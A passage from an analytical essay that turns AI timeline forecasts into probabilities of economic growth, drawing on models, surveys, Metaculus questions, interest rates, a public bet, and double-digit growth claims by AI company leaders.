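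Epoch AI warns that GATE probably also makes poor predictions around full automation. Training in the model is useful mainly because it lets AI do more human tasks, so the planner stops training once AI can do all of them. Real companies would presumably keep training, since AI could then learn to do things no person can. Growth in the model also levels off after full automation because TFP is held constant, so this result is not evidence that growth would stop accelerating in reality.

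Golub wanted a version of the model simple enough for an economist to explain to a colleague in a short conversation. Fradkin thought the model was useful mainly because it makes AI researchers and economists state their assumptions in the same terms. GATE does this well. Anyone who rejects 23 percent growth can quickly trace it to the planner's spending and the omission of robots from the model.

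Epoch AI calls GATE's results conditional and doesn't present them as its own forecasts. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, posted by someone who had not listened to the podcast, reports that two contributors to GATE disagree about when AI will cause a large increase in economic growth. Ege Erdil, who started the project, expects it to take 30 to 35 years or more, while Matthew Barnett expects 10 to 15. They disagree about how hard it will be to build AI that can pursue goals on its own over long periods, which GATE reduces to the amount of training compute.

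## From dates for advanced AI to probabilities of growth

GATE calculates growth for one set of assumptions at a time. Someone who thinks advanced AI might arrive in 2030, in 2035 or much later has to run such a model once for each date and then combine the results. The calculation is the one for any set of scenarios with probabilities attached:

expected size of the economy = sum over all dates of (probability of the date × size if AI arrives then)

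The probability of fast growth is a sum over the possible arrival dates for advanced AI. Each term is the probability of that date multiplied by the probability that growth passes some threshold, such as 15 percent a year, if AI arrives then. "Not by the target year" counts as one of the dates, so the probabilities of the dates add up to 100 percent.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the economy grows by 2 percent a year until AI arrives and by 10 percent a year afterward. If AI arrives in 2030, the economy in 2040 is 1.02^4 × 1.10^10 = 2.8 times as large as in 2026. If AI arrives in 2035, it is 1.9 times as large, and if AI hasn't arrived by 2040, 1.3 times. If these three cases have probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 percent, the mean is about 1.95 times the 2026 economy.

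That is equivalent to 4.9 percent annual growth. The median, or middle outcome, is 1.92, which in this case is close to the mean. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Change | Mean size in 2040 (2026 = 1) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| Weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 2.33 | 2.81 |
| Weights of 30%, 19% and 51% | 1.88 | 1.32 |
| Fast growth starts 2 years after AI arrives | 1.75 | 1.65 |
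| Fast growth starts 5 years after AI arrives | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| Growth of 20% after AI arrives | 3.43 | 2.97 |
| Even chance that growth stays at 2% after AI arrives | 1.63 | 1.32 |

In the third row, only 11 percentage points of probability move from 2035 to "not by 2040". The mean hardly changes, but the median drops to the path without AI because that path now has more than half of the probability. Someone who reports only the median would seem to have ruled out transformative AI by 2040.

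People argue far more about when AI will arrive than about the lag between its arrival and fast growth, but a five-year lag removes about 70 percent of what AI adds to the mean by 2040. Halving the probability that AI arrives at all would remove less, lowering the mean to 1.63.

The mean and median also differ when growth after AI's arrival is uncertain, because a few very fast paths raise the mean. RAND, a US research institute, compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. It used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the uncertain inputs at random many times. Annual GDP growth was higher in the second world by a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. RAND assumes that the advanced AI is safe and that people deploy it successfully, so it treats these results as an upper bound.

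### What has to be settled first

To turn a date for advanced AI into a probability of growth, we need to know how the forecast defines advanced AI. In the draft report that Davidson drew on in 2021, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by about 20 to 30 percent a year, and put the chance of it arriving by 2100 at about 80 percent. That estimate is already a forecast of growth, so multiplying it by a probability that growth follows would count the same doubts twice. A date for AI that can do all office work, however, leaves open what happens to growth.

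The lag between capability and use may also depend on when the capability arrives. If AI masters office work in 2030, companies may need several more years to build robots and power plants, whereas by 2035 they might already have them. If, in the example, a 2030 arrival takes five years to affect growth and a 2035 arrival affects it at once, growth changes in 2035 either way, and the economy of 2040 is the same size whichever date is right.

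The last input is the growth rate once people are using the AI, and models differ enormously on it. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, moving AGI from 20 years away to 5 makes the economy nearly four times as large after two decades. For an economist who expects AI to add half a percentage point to annual growth, the same change of date would be almost irrelevant.

### Timelines in late 2026

Some of the shortest current timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will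 arrive before 2028.

These dates have moved quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an earlier milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, shortened the group's timelines only slightly. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, at that point gave a 50 percent chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

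The main reason for the November change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI has sped up progress at the company to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure, and a later date if they also require a match with their estimate for May.

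Most of these methods lean on evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions. Their forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, although they are urging companies and governments to do so. To use their 35 to 65 percent as weights, we must multiply by the chance that no such slowdown happens. If that chance were 80 percent, and a slowdown ruled out arrival before 2028, the range would fall to 28 to 52 percent.

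Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and those who overestimated it were mostly AI company leaders, who did so only slightly. This is a reason to give early dates more weight, but not to shorten the lag or raise the growth rate, because Todd scored predictions about AI, not GDP.

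### Davidson's estimate from 2021

In an early attempt to get from AI timelines to a probability of growth, Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, multiplied two estimates. The first was a chance of more than 30 percent that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2100. The second was a chance of more than a third that explosive growth would follow if it did. Together they give a probability of explosive growth by 2100 of at least 10 percent.

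The first number was a cautious reading of widely differing estimates. Cotra's draft gave a probability of about 80 percent by 2100, while Davidson's own earlier work, based on analogies with past technologies, gave about 20 percent. In a 2017 survey, AI practitioners put the chance of full automation by 2080 at around 30 or 60 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

Davidson reached the second number by weighing objections. He thought it less than 50 percent likely that a bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth, but had spent little time on the question. His reasons for thinking such growth possible included that China had sustained nearly 10 percent for four decades, that people already manage businesses growing at 30 percent a year, and that only one country would need to remove the obstacles.

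Davidson also gave at least a 25 percent chance that growth would slow to about 1.4 percent a year, a rate at which the world economy doubles about every 50 years. Slower population growth makes researchers scarcer, and without advanced AI, ideas would keep getting harder to find. A single average forecast would not show either possibility.

Economists who forecast growth to 2100 in the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find were much more confident. All of them thought it 90 percent likely that GDP per person would grow by an average of less than 5 percent a year. Davidson pointed out that nobody had asked them about less likely outcomes or mentioned advanced AI.

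The 2021 estimate is now mostly of historical interest because its first number is out of date. Someone who now puts the chance of human-level AI arriving in time at 90 percent, and keeps Davidson's second number at a third, gets 30 percent instead of 10. A much higher estimate would require raising the second number, and faster AI progress is only indirect evidence about that number.

### Forecasts that assume a level of AI progress

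The 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues separates the same two questions, and its results can be put straight into the weighting formula. Economists gave the scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 average probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. Their median forecasts for US growth were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. The weighted sum is 2.5 percent, exactly their median forecast when they weren't told to assume anything. (Medians don't have to add up like this, but the researchers did ask respondents to reconsider forecasts that contradicted each other.)

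With these growth rates, the timeline for advanced AI has little effect on the growth forecast. An economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise the forecast from 2.5 to 3.3 percent. One reason the change is small is that the forecast covers average growth from 2025 to 2029, while the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. Even if businesses used every new ability immediately, most of the effect could come after 2029.

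The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 don't have this problem, since they leave at least 14 years for AI to spread.

| Group | Median growth, 2045–2049, after rapid AI progress | Range (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

The range shows the median of each group's answers for the 10th and 90th percentiles. So even the typical AI expert, told to assume AI beats people at most cognitive and physical work by 2030, saw only about a 10 percent chance of growth above 9.3 percent. Many economists expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did, and also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an aging population. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth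 rates because the survey displayed those rates prominently.

Medians also may not reflect a small chance of a boom. A 5 percent chance of 30 percent growth would add 1.4 percentage points to someone's expected growth rate but could leave the median unchanged. When Karger and colleagues combined each group's forecasts into one distribution, they capped growth at 10 percent to limit the influence of extreme answers. For AI experts assuming rapid progress, the 90th percentile reached the cap in both periods. The survey is therefore a poor guide to the mean, though a good one to what a typical respondent expects.

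In the combined forecasts of growth to 2030, disagreement among the economists about AI's effects accounts for 16 percent of the total variance, while disagreement about how fast AI will advance accounts for only 0.3 percent. Nearly all the rest is individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Some respondents may have pictured different kinds of AI under the same scenario, which would make the 16 percent somewhat too high. But a separate panel in February gave rapid progress a higher probability and still made much the same economic forecasts.

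Users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, have been much more bullish. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI* (2024), they forecast how fast the world economy will be growing by then. In mid-2025, the median forecast from 32 users was 9.4 percent a year, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 3.9 to 23.3 percent. If AGI arrived in 2030 and the economy then grew at 3.9, 9.4 or 23.3 percent a year for ten years, it would be 1.6, 2.7 or 8.8 times as large in 2040 as it is today.

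A second question, Barnett's *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, is whether a year of 30 percent growth will occur within 15 years of such AI. In late 2024, its 165 forecasters put the chance at 57 percent. That is fairly close to the roughly 50 percent that Erdil and Besiroglu gave for explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor, and to Davidson's "more than a third".

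A third question, Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, is about the first year in which world GDP is 25 percent above every earlier year. The estimate in July 2026 was 3.35 years. If that means 3.35 years *after* AGI, it fits badly with the first question, where forecasters gave less than a one-in-four chance of growth above 23.3 percent five years after AGI. Some mismatch is unsurprising, since different people answered the questions in different years. It would still be unwise to multiply a lag from one question by a growth rate from another.

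### What interest rates reveal

Investors lose money when their forecasts are wrong, while survey respondents usually lose nothing. In 2023, Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, can show whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save for then, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have even less. Both groups would save less and borrow more, which would raise long-term real rates. If markets make good use of what investors know, low long-term real rates are evidence that transformative AI isn't close.

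The textbook version of the argument is

r = ρ + η × g

where r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth in consumption, and ρ (impatience) and η (reluctance to postpone consumption) are the same as in Korinek and Suh's formula for long-run growth, which rearranges this one. With η at 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by one point, and with η at 2, by two points.

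When people are unsure about growth, rates rise by less than they would if people were sure of the average forecast. A bond that pays out in 2040 is worth most to its owner if AI hasn't arrived and everyone is poorer than they had hoped, so that possibility affects the price more than its probability alone would justify. With the invented weights of 30, 30 and 40 percent, the bond's real rate should be about 2.1 percentage points higher than without AI if η is 1, and 3.6 points higher if η is 2.

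With weights of 10, 10 and 80 percent, interest rates rise by only 0.6 to 1 percentage point. Government deficits or a change in central bank policy could easily move rates by that much. Interest rates can therefore be evidence against the idea that most investors confidently expect an AI boom, but they provide little evidence about whether investors see a one-in-five chance of one.

Halperin, Chow and Mazlish compared long-term real interest rates with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, using data up to 2022, and found that higher rates tended to come before faster growth. None of these economies came close to sustained growth of 10 percent a year over that period, so applying the pattern to transformative AI relies more on the theory than on the data.

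One reply is that the markets may be wrong. Most of the people who manage large sums have probably not thought hard about AGI, and those who have can't easily correct the price of government bonds. A fund that bet on rising rates might have to wait ten years to be proved right, and its clients could leave long before then. If the fund expected human extinction, it could profit only if rates rose beforehand.

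A more serious problem is that the formula concerns the consumption of people who buy bonds, and they may not share in the growth. If they expect AI to take their jobs while others collect the profits, they may save more, which pushes rates down, as Korinek noted in the Bank of England lecture. Interest rates could then stay low ahead of an enormous rise in GDP. High rates aren't clear evidence of coming growth either, because heavy borrowing to build data centers raises them whether or not the data centers pay off.

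### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, five people bet on whether US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll, who has written with Alex Imas about what such growth would require, proposed the bet. He staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000 against $25,000 each from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026).

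The odds are four to one, so the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. To win, MacAskill's side needs one quarter in which GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count. The bettors also agreed that only humans count as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

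The 20 percent reflects odds that both sides accepted, not a market forecast. This suggests that MacAskill's side thinks the true chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. MacAskill's side may think it is much higher, since $100,000 is worth less to someone in an economy that has just grown by 15 percent. That reasoning fits Albanie and Cohen better than MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity. No one has put money aside, so payment depends entirely on the bettors' concern for their reputations.

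The Marginal Revolution blog post *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but calls the disagreement genuine and important. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) relayed economist Arnold Kling's description of the bet, which gave the same odds but different stakes, $80,000 from Moll against $20,000. It also put the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's, though neither name appears in the August terms.

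The threshold is high. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP grows by about 16.6 percent in the year before 2030, or around 16 percent per person, so MacAskill's side would win the bet by about one percentage point. If growth instead rose to 10 percent and stayed there, the economy would double every seven years, but Moll's side would still win.

Matthew Barnett made an earlier bet with Ted Sanders, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption in any year before 2043 is more than 30 percent above its previous peak. The energy condition would cover a boom in factories and data centers that GDP statistics understate because the goods have become so cheap.

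The weighting formula can also be used in reverse, to find the beliefs that would justify taking one side of a bet at given odds. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. If we ignore later arrivals, a 20 percent chance of 15 percent growth by 2033 requires a 31 to 57 percent chance that such AI leads to that growth. Someone could therefore accept these very short timelines and still side with Moll, for example because robots, permits and power plants are likely to take more than six years. Counting arrivals after 2027 lowers the required probability, to 25 percent if such AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving early enough to matter.

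## Double-digit growth claims by AI company leaders

The odds in Moll's bet imply that even a single year of 15 percent growth by 2033 is unlikely, but some people who build AI expect growth that fast or much faster. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) quotes several of them and cites the economist Tom Cunningham's compilation of AI growth forecasts for 2025 to 2035 as evidence that double-digit predictions are common among AI insiders. We can't infer from the compilation how common these predictions are, because people who expect ordinary growth have little reason to announce it.

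Most of these predictions come from interviews, speeches and social media posts, where the speaker rarely spells out the conditions.

### Dario Amodei

In a New York Times interview published on February 12, 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year, according to Moll and Imas' summary. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* called 20 percent annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario". In May 2025, he described to Axios a possible future in which "the economy grows at 10% a year" and a fifth of people have no job. None of these statements is a forecast with a date and a probability.

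According to *Read With Me*, a reader's notes on his interview with The Wall Street Journal at Davos in January 2026, he feared that about 10 million people, mainly in Silicon Valley, could form a separate economy growing at 50 percent a year. If that economy began as a tenth of US output and the rest grew at 2 percent a year, national growth would be 6.8 percent in the first year and would pass 15 percent in the fifth.

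That calculation assumes that the prices of the fast-growing economy's products don't fall, but AI prices are falling quickly. Nolan cites Ramp data showing that the price of a million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, fell 41 percent between March and August. If prices fall faster than use grows, the sector's share of GDP shrinks even as it produces more.

Amodei explained his reasoning in more detail in a February interview with Patel. It rests on what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a very large number of copies of an AI as able as the best human experts. He gave a 95 to 99 percent chance that this arrives within ten years. He also had a hunch that it would take one to three years, which he described as "more like a 50/50 thing".

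He was less sure how quickly the economy would use it. Large companies have to get through legal review, security checks and several layers of management. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after the technology, or possibly five. Adding the two delays puts that revenue between early 2028 and early 2034.

Trillions of dollars in AI revenue would not by themselves bring double-digit growth. If AI companies' annual revenue rose by $3 trillion over three years, and every dollar were new American output, US growth would be about three percentage points higher, or roughly 5 percent a year. For growth to reach 10 or 15 percent, AI's customers would also have to gain far more from it than they pay for it.

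Amodei also said that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and had reached around $10 billion at the end of 2025. At that pace it would reach $10 trillion by the end of 2028, almost a third of US GDP. He didn't expect this, because "the GDP is only so large," and he guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026.

Amodei is cautious about Anthropic's spending because a company has to commit to data centers long before it knows what they will earn. He told Patel that being wrong by a couple of years "can be ruinous". Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports his warning that a forecast wrong by even one year could mean bankruptcy. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, investors supply about $65 trillion in extra capital by 2030. If a CEO who expects expert-level AI within three years can't safely build ahead of revenue, less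 convinced investors will probably hold back too, and growth will be slower.

### Elon Musk and Sholto Douglas

Elon Musk has made the boldest near-term claim, writing on X in December 2025 that "double-digit growth is coming within 12 to 18 months." He added that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years if "applied intelligence" is a proxy for economic growth.

The first window runs from this month to June 2027, so the claim hasn't failed yet. But Musk no longer seems to hold it. On September 18, 2026, he posted a guess that AI would roughly double US growth in 2027, "from ~2% to ~4%. Maybe even more", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). The two posts are consistent only if the period of double-digit growth is very short, such as one quarter at an annualized rate of 10 percent.

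Even 4 percent growth would be well above the IMF's 2.3 percent forecast for 2027. It is close to the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, in which GDP is about 2.5 percent above the no-AI path at the start of 2028. It would also be hard to interpret, because growth was faster during the dot-com boom, and a boom in building data centers could raise growth for a year whether or not AI was making anyone else more productive.

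Musk's condition that output grows in step with applied intelligence assumes most of what economists dispute. It holds only if intelligence is the only thing in short supply. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making all cognitive work infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 18 percent if the rest of the economy stayed fixed. For triple-digit growth, machines would also have to do the physical work and build more machines very quickly. Musk expects humanoid robots, which Tesla is developing, to do that work.

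In mid-August 2026, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people on X to try "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". Musk endorsed the post within hours. Moll and Imas interpret it as 100 percent growth a year, but the phrase they quote gives no doubling time, and different doubling times imply very different growth rates.

| Doublings between 2030 and 2040 | Growth per year | Size of the economy in 2040 (2030 = 1) |
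|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2 |
| 2 | 15% | 4 |
| 3 | 23% | 8 |
| 5 | 41% | 32 |
| 10 | 100% | 1,024 |

Two doublings, the fewest the plural allows, would require about the same growth rate as the top of Amodei's range. Ten would require faster growth than the 80 percent a year that Binder calculated for a fully automated economy that reinvests everything but still has to wait for construction and deliveries.

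### Jack Clark's $44 trillion

Of these speakers, only Clark takes his number from a published model. On October 17, 2026, he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok. Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026) reports that he cited an internal Anthropic model in which AI could expand the US economy to $44 trillion by 2030, from just over $30 trillion now. He said the figure "sounds very outlandish" but was "implicated by the technology continuing to get better".

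The number matches the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. According to 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on the lecture, US GDP in their model would be $33.5 trillion (in 2025 prices) in 2030 without AI. The extreme scenario raises this by 32.4 percent to $44.4 trillion, compared with $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario and $36.3 trillion in the substantial one.

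Clark did state a condition, but it is much weaker than the model's, because AI keeps getting better in all three scenarios, including the one in which it adds only $0.6 trillion. The $44 trillion also depends on AI having far wider reach and use in the extreme scenario, and on AI creating no new human tasks.

News reports varied in how much of this they included. Reuters mentioned neither the extreme scenario nor the two lower figures. 财联社, a Chinese financial newswire, said in *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026) that the forecast held "under certain conditions" but named only one, continued progress in the technology. Its headline attributed a gain of nearly 50 percent to AI, but that figure includes growth that the model projects without AI. EconoTimes put the extreme scenario in its headline, *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026).

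A later article, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), gave the condition as "singularity-like conditions". Clark says these already exist. He declares that "The singularity is here" in the text of the lecture, which he published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He means progress too fast for people to keep up with, not the infinite output that the term implies in growth models. For an audience that accepts his claim, the condition is already met and the scenario becomes a forecast.

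Clark expects slow diffusion, which suggests a lower number. If AI could do half of all tasks but people used it for them only 20 percent of the time, as in the modest scenario, AI would take part in a third as much work as in the extreme scenario. The gain would also be roughly a third as large, bringing GDP to about $37 trillion.

The source of growth also differs between the lecture and the model. Clark expects science to transform the economy, and told the audience that such growth would require new industries and inventions. In the model's extreme scenario, discoveries in fields such as medicine or materials add almost nothing by 2030, and nearly all the gain comes from AI doing existing office work and from the capital this attracts.

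### A billion virtual scientists

The world has about 10 million researchers, and Clark suggested that it might one day have a billion virtual ones, according to *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026), a profile in the Chinese business publication 虎嗅网. He imagined each human scientist directing hundreds or thousands of AI scientists.

The semi-endogenous growth model can turn this into a growth rate. For the economy as a whole, the ratio r is about 0.3, and λ might be 0.6, which makes β equal to 2. If TFP had been growing by 1 percent a year and research input grew 100-fold overnight, TFP would grow by about 15 percent in the first year but by only 4 percent in the tenth, because ideas get harder to find. Over the decade it would double. Clark acknowledges in the lecture that research productivity has fallen for half a century while the number of researchers has grown.

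So a billion AI scientists could bring several years of double-digit growth, but this calculation generously assumes that each has a laboratory and that businesses adopt every discovery at once. If thinking became 100 times as plentiful while other research inputs stayed the same, and thinking made up 60 percent of research inputs, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume for chips, total research input would rise about 16-fold instead of 100-fold. TFP would then grow by about 5 percent in the first year. To sustain double-digit growth, the number of AI scientists and the amount of equipment they use would have to keep multiplying.

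### Leopold Aschenbrenner's 30 percent

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom people often quote alongside the company leaders, had already left OpenAI when he published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Moll and Imas quote the essay's claim that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond".

Aschenbrenner makes the claim in a chapter on superintelligence, and it depends on much stronger conditions than Amodei's. He expects AI that matches human researchers to automate AI research and quickly produce AI far beyond human ability. He then expects that AI to speed up the rest of science and run factories that build more robots. He argues that very fast growth follows fairly directly from economists' models once machines can do all human labor.

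This describes the models accurately. With full automation, a capital stock worth a year's output and half of output saved, the accumulation formula gives 45 percent growth. The essay also concedes that regulation and social resistance could slow measured GDP growth, for example if the law still required human lawyers and doctors. The 30 percent figure depends on full automation, including of physical work, and the models don't predict when that will happen. The essay's evidence for this happening within a decade comes mainly from trends in computing power and AI ability.

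### The claims next to the models

Each of these growth rates appears somewhere in the models, along with a list of what has to happen first.

| Claim | Main basis | Similar result in a model | What it takes in that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 10–15% a year | Many copies of expert-level AI | 15.4% in 2029 (Anthropic Institute, extreme) | AI takes part in 30% of all work, and capital is 56% above the no-AI path |
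| Clark: $44 trillion by 2030 | A formal model | The same scenario | The same |
| Musk: about 4% in 2027 | A guess | Roughly the substantial scenario | AI takes part in about 4% of all work by the start of 2028 |
| Aschenbrenner: 30% or more | AI improving AI, then robots | Over 30% (GATE) | AI can do 50–70% of all tasks, including physical ones, after enormous investment |
| Douglas, if doublings are yearly: 100% | Not stated in the quoted phrase | 101% (Binder) | Machines do all work, people reinvest everything, and construction causes no delays |

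Amodei's range is the least demanding of the double-digit claims because it can be reached without robots, but AI would still have to take part in about twenty times as much work as it did in mid-2026. The 30 and 100 percent claims require a growing number of machines that do physical work. Without them, neither abundant expert-level software nor faster AI research is enough.

### Old predictions

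None of the leaders' double-digit growth claims has passed its deadline yet, but some of their predictions about AI itself have. In 2023, Amodei told Patel that within three years, AI would be hard to tell apart from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in February that this had come true, but he was dissatisfied because he had assumed such a system would automate large parts of white-collar work, and it had not.

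Anthropic also predicted that AI at least as intellectually capable as Nobel Prize winners would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. That looks about right for mathematics. In his lecture, Clark credits AI with core insights behind solutions to long-open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The US economy is still growing at close to 2 percent.

This record supports the leaders' predictions about what AI will be able to do, but it counts against hastily inferring GDP growth from those abilities. It doesn't refute the claim of 10 to 15 percent growth, because the lag Amodei allowed for has barely begun.

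### Commercial interest and inside knowledge

All of these speakers stand to gain if investors believe them. Clark gave the lecture while Anthropic was preparing to go public, and a month later the company raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. 虎嗅网 cites a Forbes estimate of Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion. Musk's companies sell AI and are developing robots, and Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund that bets on AI.

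Anthropic's valuation makes more sense if growth is fast. Wolfers and Vanek Smith (2026), in *One Quadrillion Dollars*, suppose that AI permanently raises US productivity by 50 percent. That gain would be worth $15 trillion a year, or about $300 trillion in total if investors value it like a bond paying 5 percent. Anthropic's valuation would be half a percent of that total. In the modest scenario, the same method values AI's gains for the US economy at about $11 trillion, and Anthropic's valuation would be about a seventh of that.

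Having a stake in a claim doesn't make it false, and the leaders also say many things that are awkward for a company seeking investors. Amodei warns of mass unemployment, and in Bangkok Clark asked for "unusual and serious rules" on AI. But warnings can also make a product sound powerful, so they are weak evidence of candor. Anthropic's caution about spending is better evidence, because the company gives up possible revenue by buying less computing power than it could.

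The leaders' best reply to skeptics is that they see systems the public doesn't, including models still in training. They also know how much of their own companies' work AI already does. Todd scored past predictions about AI progress and found the leaders' record better than most. In February, Amodei estimated that AI coding tools were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15 to 20 percent, compared with about 5 percent six months earlier, and expected the effect to compound. By October, METR thought the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the change to AI.

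Inside knowledge is much less useful for forecasting the rest of the economy. Developers can't learn from an unreleased model how soon a hospital will change its procedures or how many electrical transformers a factory can make. Even at Anthropic, output figures can overstate how much faster progress has become. Clark says its researchers now write almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years, but METR found a far smaller increase in the speed of progress. Amodei himself invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that corresponds to the ceiling formula with σ near zero. Under this law, if half of a job becomes instantaneous, the whole job gets done at most twice as fast.

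Moll and Imas think insiders mostly extrapolate from their own surroundings, and also mention motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth theory. Nolan reports that Moll compares this to Germany in 2022, when industry leaders warned that losing Russian gas would wreck the economy. The leaders knew their own factories well, but the wider economy adapted better than they expected.

AI company leaders work in unusual surroundings, because their staff mostly write software, the work AI has changed most. Ramp's economist told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, AI companies have yet to build a product that makes most white-collar workers meaningfully more productive. Patel suggested to Amodei that AI advanced quickly in coding because the code itself is a written record of the job, and doubted that many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that a model can learn by reading the code what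 might take a new employee six months to learn. His reply leaves open how well AI will do in jobs where much less is written down.

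## What must hold for double-digit growth within fifteen years

Moll and Imas agree with the AI companies about the technology. They are extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. They also accept that growth theory allows double-digit growth, and can produce it in an undergraduate textbook model by letting capital replace labor. But they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

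They argue that double-digit growth requires five things at once. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on what machines produce. Someone has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to make it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the gain. Finally, automated research has to make technology improve explosively.

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth. They rated regulation, fixed resources, slow automation and unreliable AI "unlikely" to prevent it, and the difficulty of research "very unlikely". However, they were asking about 30 percent growth in world output by 2100, while Moll and Imas are asking about 10 percent growth in advanced economies by about 2041. A twenty-year delay would rule out growth by the 2041 date, even though it would hardly affect whether growth reaches 30 percent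 by 2100.

### How much richer in fifteen years?

Moll and Imas suggest that before naming a growth rate, people should ask how much richer they expect to be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, while becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent, which, if sustained, would make people a hundred times as rich after 30 years. Parekh (2026), in *'Not So Fast' in AI*, finds this arithmetic persuasive and adds that AI products keep arriving more slowly than either enthusiasts or alarmists predict.

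Working out how large an economy would become at a predicted growth rate is a good check on careless predictions, but intuition about what size is plausible can also mislead. China's economy grew nearly 10 percent a year for four decades and became roughly forty times as large, which few people would have guessed beforehand.

The exercise also concerns average growth. If growth rose evenly from 2 percent now to 10 percent in 2041, the economy would be only 2.4 times as large by then. Someone can therefore expect the economy to slightly more than double by 2041 and still expect double-digit growth that year.

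### Automation across the whole economy

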